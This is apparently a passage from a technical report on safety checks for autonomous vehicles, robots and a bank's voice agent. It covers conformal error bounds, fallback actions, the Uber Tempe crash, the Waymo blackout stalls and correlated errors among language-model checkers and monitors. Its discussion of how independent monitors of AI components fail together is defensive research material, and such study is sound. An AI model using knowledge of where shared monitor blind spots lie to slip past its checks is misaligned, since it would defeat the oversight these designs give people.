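A single error bound has to be large enough for the conditions where perception is worst. Perception error often depends on the system's state, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and a laser scanner may get misleading reflections at certain angles.

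One method divides the possible states into regions and uses conformal prediction to bound the perception error in each. A search algorithm chooses the regions so that the bounds add as little uncertainty as possible to the predicted motion. The method then calculates every state the system could reach within those bounds and checks that none is unsafe. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these bounds gave a much smaller range of reachable states than bounds that varied only with time, which makes it easier to prove that a safe system is safe.

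In the braking example, a robot could move faster if its error bound depended on distance. Suppose its distance error can reach 0.8 m at long range but only 0.2 m when the person is close. At a measured 3.0 m, the general bound of 0.8 m would limit the robot to 2.13 m/s, while the close-range bound would allow 2.49 m/s.

However, the robot's true state is uncertain, so it may be unclear which bound applies. Near the border between two regions, the robot should use the larger of the two bounds. Geng and colleagues face a similar problem in their proofs. When the reachable states span several regions, the analysis splits into branches, which can become too numerous to manage. They merge similar branches, which makes the analysis faster but less precise.

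### From each observation to the whole run

A coverage level of 99% usually applies to one observation, so coverage over a whole run can be much lower. If a robot makes 30 observations and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 prediction sets contain the truth is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With 95% coverage, it is about 21%. If the errors may not be independent, 99% coverage at each step guarantees only that this chance is at least 70%.

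A miss doesn't always cause an accident, because the action may be safe anyway, but a team that wants a guarantee for the whole run can't rely on that. With the Bonferroni correction, a 95% guarantee over 30 steps needs 99.83% coverage at each step, which takes at least 599 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues warn that bounds calculated this way become too wide to be practical as runs get longer.

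Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, avoid this by treating the whole error history of a run as one sample:

1. Record many complete runs, including the true state and the estimated state at every sampling time.
2. For each run, keep only the largest error.
3. Sort these largest errors and choose the threshold in the usual conformal way.
4. Have the controller treat every obstacle as larger by that amount, plus an allowance for error growth between samples.

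This applies the idea behind Kotte's joint threshold for three pipeline stages to sampling times instead of stages. A new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the errors within a run can be closely related because the method does not treat them as separate samples. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs of any length, and more runs make the threshold more stable.

Jahanshahi and Chen took the largest error from each of 500 simulated runs of a vehicle moving between round obstacles. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the 476th smallest of these errors, which was 0.0742. This extra margin was small compared with the obstacles' radius of 2, and the vehicle could still pass between them.

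Calibration data are harder to collect outside a simulator. Each run needs the full true state, including velocity, so a real robot might need a motion-capture system or much better sensors during calibration. The runs must also use the same controller and safety filter as the finished system. But the filter depends on the threshold, so changing the threshold can change how the robot moves and what errors it makes. The team may have to recalibrate several times until the threshold stops changing.

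The proof also requires valid limits on how fast the error can grow between samples and on how errors affect the estimator. If no available control satisfies the safety condition and the software relaxes it, the guarantee no longer applies. Like other conformal guarantees, the 95% holds only on average, here over runs.

The simulation shows how much depends on the calibration runs. Random pushes of up to 0.1 in each direction disturbed the vehicle but largely cancelled out over five seconds. The estimator never uses measurements to correct its velocity estimate, so a steady push of 0.1, such as a constant wind, would leave that estimate wrong by 0.5 after five seconds. That error is nearly seven times the calibrated threshold, even though the push never exceeds the limit used in calibration.

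## Fallback actions and what vehicle incidents show about them

A controller that allows for perception errors will sometimes find no action it can approve, as happened when the taxiway shield left its robot stuck. The system then needs a fallback action, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. A poorly chosen fallback can itself cause harm. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car's fallback came too late to save a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2025, a fallback that was reasonable for one car blocked streets when hundreds of cars used it on the same evening.

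### Choosing a fallback

A good fallback meets three requirements:

1. It is safe in every state that is still possible.
2. The system can carry it out with the sensors and components it still trusts.
3. The system can complete it before the danger arrives.

Suppose mud covers the right-hand camera of a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). Pulling onto the right shoulder would normally be best, but the car can no longer detect a cyclist there. Braking in its lane requires only the brakes and the front sensors. Braking gently at 3 m/s², the car would stop in 6.7 s and 67 m. If fog limits the front sensors to 50 m, it could hit a stationary obstacle before it stops. From 17 m/s, the same braking would stop it in 48 m, within the sensors' range.

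The car therefore has to slow down as the fog thickens, so that its fallback is still available when it needs it. For the same reason, it shouldn't enter a junction unless it can get all the way across. If no option meets all three requirements, the system has to compare expected harms, as the bank does when it decides whether to ask.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the intended end point of an automated vehicle's fallback a minimal risk condition. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the vehicle can't complete its trip. A typical example is a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. The concept comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system has to manage the fallback itself.

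The word "minimal" suggests that little risk remains, but the definition sets no limit on it. The legal scholar Bryant Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that J3016 should set one. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith's objection is sensible because such a car may have reduced the risk to its own passengers by creating one for the traffic behind it.

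### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The hazards in ISO 21448 come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an incomplete specification or technology that isn't good enough for the situation. A "triggering condition" turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway.

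Under the standard, developers identify such hazards, look for the insufficiencies and conditions behind them, and decide whether the vehicle's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict what it may do or have it hand over control. They then test known scenarios, evaluate the remaining risk from unknown ones and keep monitoring after release. The standard also covers remote assistance when it can lead to a hazard. Developers must justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so following the standard doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety.

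### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Tempe crash fits this description, because the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit was travelling at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system recorded:

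| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
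| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The human operator takes the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

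The system detected her early enough but kept losing track of where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated a woman who had been crossing steadily as a new object with no known movement.

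The system assigned no goal to objects with certain labels. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

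### The delay and the disabled brakes

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed braking for one second. During that time, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

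If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay without exceeding its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have been enough. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 s to reach that deceleration, and the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph when it reached her.

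Losing the tracking history did more harm. The car was 74 m away 3.9 s before impact, and steady braking at only 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Uber later ran the crash data through revised software that kept an object's history when its label changed, and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's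 track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the standard car could avoid the dummy or slow down significantly. Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on as a second, separate safeguard.

### Probable cause and design causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these design choices. It found that her phone had distracted her. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

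In separate findings about the design, the NTSB concluded that Uber hadn't adequately managed the system's known limitations, that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk, and that disabling Volvo's systems removed a layer of protection.

These findings are compatible with the probable cause, because the operator was the system's main fallback. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the car's only alert came 0.2 s before impact, too late to be useful. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and Uber had earlier removed the second person from its test cars. The board describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Designers should therefore expect a person who rarely needs to intervene to miss some emergencies.

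### Responding to an object without a reliable label

The more general fault was a rule that required a stable label before the car would respond to an approaching object. Uncertainty about whether the object was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else led the system to predict less movement. It should have made the car more careful, because under every label the object was solid and getting closer to the car's lane.

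A safer rule would use the object's position and movement first. It would keep the object's history whenever its label changed, and slow the car if any plausible path of the object crossed the car's path. A reliable label could then justify less caution, for example if the object is a parked car. For an object with no history, the rule could allow for movement at walking or cycling speed.

This rule would cause more false alarms, which was Uber's original worry. Uber reported no increase in them after removing the delay and making its other changes, but it was then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph. A milder response also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the car slows from 20 to 15 m/s at 2 m/s² and then speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 0.6 s. At 15 m/s, it needs 44% less distance to brake to a stop than at 20 m/s.

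### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment.

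City officials described the consequences at a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, so the backup for moving a stuck car failed along with the confirmations.

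Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis did, but Waymo says in a filing to the state regulator that only 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. The higher figures therefore probably count stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He may be right about how each car drove, but the rule for when a car asks for confirmation was also part of the system's design. The 7,000 crossings don't prove that the confirmations were unnecessary, because Waymo's account doesn't separate the crossings cars made alone from those an assistant approved.

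### How a backlog grows

An invented example shows how quickly a handover can stop working. If reviewers clear 20 requests a minute and receive 60, the queue after t minutes is

(60 − 20) × t.

After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 20 minutes. If new requests then fall to 10 a minute, the reviewers need another 40 minutes to catch up. With 50% more reviewers from the start, 300 requests would still be waiting after ten minutes.

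A real queue might grow more slowly, since a car that is already waiting may not send another request. But stuck cars can also create new requests by blocking others. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout and suggests that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse. Dozens of Waymo cars also stalled around the fireworks on July 4, 2026. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the head of the firefighters' union described a similar chain reaction, in which the first car in a line can't determine what to do and the cars behind it stop too.

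Average demand is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. On a normal day, cars mostly send requests for help for unrelated reasons, but a blackout causes hundreds of them to send requests at once for the same reason. A company should test what happens when most of its fleet sends requests within a few minutes. It could also let one person confirm a shared fact, such as a power cut in a district, for every car there. Waymo's update takes a similar approach by giving its cars information about outages.

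Requests also need a priority and an expiry time. A request from a car that is blocking an ambulance should be handled first, and a question about whether a junction is clear is no longer worth answering after 20 minutes. Each car needs a safe fallback action in case nobody replies.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping and waiting was probably safe for most individual cars in the blackout, at least at first. It was unsafe when an ambulance needed the lane, and the cars might not get a quick answer that would let them move. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator told developers that failing to respond properly to emergency scenes is a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses (NHTSA, 2026). It rejected the idea that these scenes are rare edge cases.

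Making cars proceed by default would create a different danger. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop could have been wrong. Waymo's cars still had trouble with manually controlled junctions in November 2026, when the company issued a recall over them and over closed freeway lanes. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes one car that tried to drive past a police vehicle that was deliberately slowing all the lanes behind it.

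A graded response gives a car more options than carrying on or stopping. As uncertainty increases, the car could first slow down and leave wider margins, then avoid riskier manoeuvres, such as overtaking or turning across traffic. If the uncertainty continues, it could leave the main road and park while its perception is still good enough to do so. Stopping in a live lane would be the last resort.

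Each grade has to meet the same requirements as any other fallback. Driving at 10 mph on a freeway might be more dangerous than continuing at a moderate speed to the next exit. The system should also impose restrictions faster than it lifts them. In Tempe, the label changed several times in about a second, so slowing down would have helped little if the car had returned to full speed each time the label indicated less danger. Requiring several seconds of consistent evidence before lifting a restriction would prevent this.

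### Graded responses for the bank agent

The bank's phone agent can also give up some actions and keep others. The right restriction depends on which information has become unreliable:

| Problem | What the agent may still do | What it must stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy line makes amounts doubtful | Send an amount that the caller types or approves in the app | Send money on the basis of a spoken amount alone |
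| The record of today's transfers is unavailable | Send money after verifying the caller | Assume that today's total is zero |
| Someone may be coaching the caller | Hold the payment while staff contact the customer separately | Add payees or raise limits |
| The recogniser is failing on most calls | Block a lost card and direct callers to the app | Make any transfer by voice |

In the last row, the agent can still block a card because the bank can easily reverse the block, and refusing a genuine request could let a thief keep spending. But the agent should confirm the request, since a wrongly blocked card could leave someone unable to pay to get home.

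Holding a payment works as a fallback for most of these problems. It prevents a wrong transfer whether the caller said 900 or 1,900, even if the recogniser fails. But the bank has to apply the hold before the money leaves, because it may not be able to recall an instant transfer. Callers with urgent bills also need another way to pay, such as the app or a priority line to staff.

The bank should also avoid Uber's mistake of requiring a label before responding. If the check applies the 1,000-dollar limit only when the intent classifier outputs "transfer", a customer could move the same sum without verification through a request labelled "pay a bill" or "close my account". The limit should apply to every tool call that sends money out of the account, however the classifier labels the request.

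Finally, the bank has to plan for many doubtful calls at once. Suppose its agent normally hands 5 calls an hour to staff who can handle 20. Then a recogniser update lowers confidence scores, and the agent hands over 60 an hour. After four hours, 160 callers are waiting. The bank could offer them the app or a scheduled callback, and put urgent payments first. It should decide this in advance, because managers facing a long queue may be tempted to loosen the check just when its inputs are least reliable.

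## Giving the check evidence of its own

Holding payments and handing over calls is costly, so a bank may add a second safety check, hoping to need these fallbacks less often. How much the second check helps depends mostly on where it gets its information.

### Two checks on one transcript

In the first section's example, the decisive word survives transcription in 90% of forbidden requests. The check misses 5% of those requests and 80% of the others, or 12.5% overall. Suppose the bank adds a second check with the same miss rates. Multiplying 12.5% by 12.5% suggests that only 1.6% of forbidden requests would get past both. But if the transcript lacks the decisive word, it lacks it for both checks. The share that gets past both is therefore

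0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.066,

or 6.6%. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the two checks succeed on different damaged transcripts. They have the same leftover words to work with, so they may well succeed and fail together. If they always did, 8.2% would get past both.

A check that works directly from the audio can help more than another transcript check, even if it is less accurate on its own. If it misses 15% of forbidden requests, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, only 0.125 × 0.15 = 1.9% get past both. The bank would need eight transcript checks to do better, even on the optimistic assumption. Using a different text model doesn't recover information missing from the transcript. Mangla tested three text models and found that their outputs barely changed with the sound of a call.

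### Common-cause error

A common-cause error is one fault, such as the lost word, that makes several components or checks fail together. An audio check avoids that fault but may share others with the transcript check. Suppose a bad phone line makes both checks fail in 3% of forbidden calls, and their other misses are unrelated. If their individual miss rates stay at 12.5% and 15%, the share of forbidden calls that gets past both is 4.2%, compared with 1.9% if all their misses were unrelated.

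*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the earlier formula for two components both being right also works for two checks both missing. It multiplies the two miss rates and adds an amount that grows with ρ, the correlation between the misses. ρ is 0.46 for the two transcript checks. If the audio check's misses had a correlation of 0.40 with the first check's, 6.6% would again get past both, and the audio check would be no better than a second transcript check. The bank should therefore measure how often both checks miss the same calls.

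Checks can differ in several ways, and some differences protect against more faults than others:

| What differs | Bank example | Robot example | What can still make both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two language models read one transcript | Two detectors process one image | A wrong transcript or a smeared lens |
| Training data | One recogniser trained on bank calls and one on general speech | One detector trained on night images and one on general images | A bad phone line or a smeared lens |
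| Sensor | The phone line and the app's own microphone | Two cameras | A noisy room or thick fog |
| Physical principle | Speech and the keypad | A camera and radar | A coached caller or a power failure |

A less accurate source can be useful if it fails at different times from the main one. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) describes a system that identifies aircraft in radio messages, with one branch that uses the transcript and another that doesn't depend on it. At word error rates up to 40%, the transcript branch was over 20% more accurate than the other. Above 60%, its accuracy fell sharply while the other branch stayed stable, and combining them improved accuracy by up to 15%.

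Lip-reading could similarly help with speech. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that picking the best words from all of Whisper's candidate transcripts of noisy recordings would leave a word error rate of 13.7%, and that adding candidates from a lip-reading model would reduce it to 4.5%. A real system would do worse because it has to pick words without a correct transcript to compare them against.

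A check could also compare spoken instructions to aircraft with the positions the aircraft broadcast, as *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) suggests. Background noise on the radio wouldn't affect the position data, but this evidence arrives late because an aircraft has to start moving before its position can reveal a misunderstanding. The test car in Tempe had a separate braking system that could have acted in time, but Uber had disabled it.

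### Different models, similar mistakes

The evidence suggests that buying the second check from another company makes its errors only a little more independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

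Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.391, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some "errors" may be defensible answers. But the estimated number of independent models stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time.

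A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose the right answer.

Some overlap in models' errors comes from the task and doesn't show that the models share a weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters all err in the same direction, so this figure probably overstates how alike the models are.

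Gorbett and colleagues' results help explain why using a second model from a different company achieves so little. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models err depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation, so a more accurate second check can be a better choice than a less similar one.

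Processing audio isn't enough to make a check independent either. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared a speech model with a cascade built on the same language model. On a news-sorting task, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of those cases the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the shared language model.

With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to work out how often all the checks fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. But it found no question that all 52 models got wrong in a set of 130 graduate-level science questions. A bank with several checks therefore has to count the calls that all of them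 miss.

A consistency test can find some shared errors without labelling any calls. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "the amount is above 1,000" and "the amount is 1,000 or less". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if the transcript has 900 instead of 1,900, both models can reject the first claim and accept the second. Their answers are then consistent but wrong, so this test can't replace labelled calls.

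### A simple checker around a complex component

Engineers faced a similar problem with complex controllers long before language models. The Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier, puts a small, trusted checker around a controller that nobody has proved safe. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers test and update controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

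- A complex controller does the normal work.
- A simple baseline controller can bring the system to safety, for example by stopping it.
- A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller if the complex one could soon make the system unsafe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, in which the baseline controller rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In the original Simplex design, engineers verify both the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a variant that stays safe even if the baseline controller is faulty.

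Suppose a robot drives towards a person at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 2.25 m to stop. The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 s, during which the robot covers 0.3 m. The robot must therefore start braking once the distance falls below 2.55 m. This rule is simple enough to prove correct, but it still needs an extra margin for errors in the measured distance.

By itself, Simplex protects against a bad controller but not against false information about the system's state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding a Simplex-style layer around systems built on foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind most current AI products. For the bank, the language-model agent would be the complex controller, and holding the payment would be the baseline action. The decision module could be a few lines of code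 that compare the amount with 1,000. Engineers could easily verify that code, but it would still approve the transfer if it received 900 as the amount.

### Separate paths for sound and words

*AudioGuard* (April 2026) gives a safety check two kinds of evidence. One component analyses the recording for a child's voice, a public figure's voice or sounds such as gunfire. Another transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of risk. A set of rules then combines their scores. For example, a rule might block a recording only if the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" both reach their thresholds.

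An answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words. Across seven test sets, AudioGuard averaged 87.1%, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio. The largest gap was on a set that combined risky voices with risky content, where AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. On the words alone, the two were nearly equal, at 93.6% and 93.4%.

The advantage on that set therefore came from recognising voices. AudioGuard's developers trained its sound component to identify over 6,000 public figures but only prompted Gemini to name the speaker. A general model may be unable or unwilling to do that, so the result is good evidence for a specialised detector but much weaker evidence for separate paths. Some of the figures also conflict. On one test set, AudioGuard was right about both sound and words 89.0% of the time but right about sound just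 79.0% of the time, which is impossible if both figures use the same definitions.

Training the text component on sentences converted to speech and back to text had a clearer benefit. Its accuracy on spoken content rose from 91.7% to 94.8%, cutting its errors by over a third. The developers also prepared test material this way, so the gain may be smaller on errors from real phone calls.

AudioGuard's two paths mostly look for different things, so one doesn't always catch what the other misses. If each path detects its part of a forbidden combination 90% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, a rule that needs both detects the combination only 81% of the time. To catch a misheard amount, the bank would need two sources for that amount. The transcript usually contains no trace of a coaching voice, so an audio detector should be able to stop the transfer by itself when it detects one.

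### What audio adds to moderation

*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from TikTok, which tested moderation models on about 163,000 samples from videos and live streams in over 100 languages. One version received a transcript and information about the post, while others received the audio and the same information. The scores below combine the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Random flagging would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

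| Input and training | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the vision and language parts frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Audio did better than transcripts, but changing the input accounts for only 0.041 of the 0.107 gain on sexual content and almost none of the gain on violence. The rest appeared when the team trained the whole model. The uncertainty ranges for transcripts and frozen audio also overlap considerably. Ye and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of sound cues from those of avoiding transcription errors and adapting the model to the platform's policies.

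A smaller study, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), classified speakers at council meetings from either the audio or Whisper transcripts. On the noisiest quarter of recordings, Gemini was right 82.0% of the time with audio and 73.3% with transcripts. On the cleanest quarter, transcripts did at least as well, so most of audio's advantage in that study probably came from avoiding transcription errors. Tone and background sounds may matter more on live streams.

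Better transcription doesn't guarantee better moderation either. Ye and colleagues trained two models with the same training budget, one on a mix of tasks that emphasised transcription and the other on a mix with more questions about the audio. The second model made more transcription errors on a multilingual test (29.9% against 20.3%) but scored higher on moderating sexual content (0.565 against 0.459).

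Both studies replaced the transcript with audio. A bank considering a second check would instead need to run both checks on the same calls and count the violations that both miss.

### A stop command that bypasses the language model

For urgent commands, a system can avoid the complex component. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built a voice-controlled robotic arm for a wheelchair. After the user says a wake phrase, the system sends the audio over the internet to a language model, which turns a request such as "bring the cup up so I can drink" into a structured command. Ordinary code then checks, among other things, that the command names a clear target, that the camera can detect the target and that the movement stays within set limits.

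The system handles the word "stop" separately from other speech. A small detector on the user's device listens for it constantly and sends a signal straight to the arm's controller, so the arm can stop even if the internet connection fails or the language model misinterprets the speech.

In tests by lab members, the system handled 55 of 60 commands correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. It stopped on all 20 stop commands, typically 0.21 s after the speaker finished the word. That is promising, but 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%. A study with wheelchair users was still awaiting ethical approval. Xiao and Cossovich don't report how often the arm stopped by mistake or how well the detector worked in noise.

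The stop detector also depends on a microphone and a clear voice. A user who is choking may be unable to say "stop", so the arm should have another control, such as a switch the user can press with their head. The bank could let a caller cancel a payment by pressing a key on the phone, without waiting for the agent to interpret a sentence.

### Modular checks or one integrated model

Researchers disagree about how far to take this separation in robots. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety checks must be separate from the model that controls the robot. Training can make a model safer, but it can't stop an unsafe action if the model fails in a new situation, so every action must also pass a separate check that can block it.

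They also argue that no single check is enough. A collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. Their design therefore has separate checks for plans and movements. To avoid shared errors, the checks should share no parameters or training goals with the robot's model, and as little training data as possible.

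Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is hard to achieve when a check is a foundation model, because models from different companies may have similar training data. Gates can also be too strict when combined. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child approaches. A plan gate with a fixed rule might freeze the robot while it is holding the pan. If the gates share information, the robot can keep 1 m from the child and put the pan down somewhere else.

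The argument for an integrated model is that information can be lost at every boundary between components. A transcript leaves out the coaching voice, and a label such as "unknown object" can leave out the direction in which someone is walking. Sinha and colleagues add that mismatches in timing or representation between modules can cause unsafe behaviour that neither module would produce alone. An integrated model can learn during training what to pass from one stage to the next. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether what it learns will be reliable, and they still support separate checks as a last layer of protection.

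*EVA-Bench* found that speech-to-speech systems broke company policies more often than cascades, so access to more information doesn't guarantee safer actions. But a separate check that receives only the model's own summary can't detect what the summary leaves out. The two positions are partly compatible, because an integrated model could choose the actions while a separate check with its own sensor could block them. The strongest argument for a modular design is that a separate component can stop an action, and that doesn't require the components to exchange only short labels.

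The remaining disagreement is whether the separate check is worth its cost. A fair experiment would give the same robot the same tasks under four designs:

1. The integrated model alone.
2. The same model with a check that receives only its outputs.
3. The same model with a check that has its own sensor.
4. An integrated model that also receives the extra sensor's data, with as much additional safety training as the check received.

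Researchers would then compare serious errors and completed tasks, both in familiar conditions and when one sensor fails. If the fourth design did as well as the third even in unfamiliar conditions, it would be hard to argue that separate checks are necessary. If it did well only in familiar conditions, the case for a modular design would be much stronger. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Until one exists, a separate check with its own evidence is the safer choice where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

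### Delay, false alarms and disagreement

A second check takes time. AudioGuard took 1.4 s per recording on a local processor, compared with 3.2 s for Gemini 3 over the internet, so part of the difference is network delay. A bank can wait 1.4 s before sending a payment, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 28 m in that time, so its collision check has to be much faster. Running two checks in parallel saves time, but the system still has to wait for the slower one unless the faster one has already blocked the action.

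A second check also affects false alarms, depending on how the bank combines the answers. Suppose each check stops 3% of permitted transfers and all their errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Forbidden requests missed | Permitted requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the transcript check | 12.5% | 3% |
| Stop the transfer if either check objects | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Stop it only if both object | 25.6% | 0.1% |

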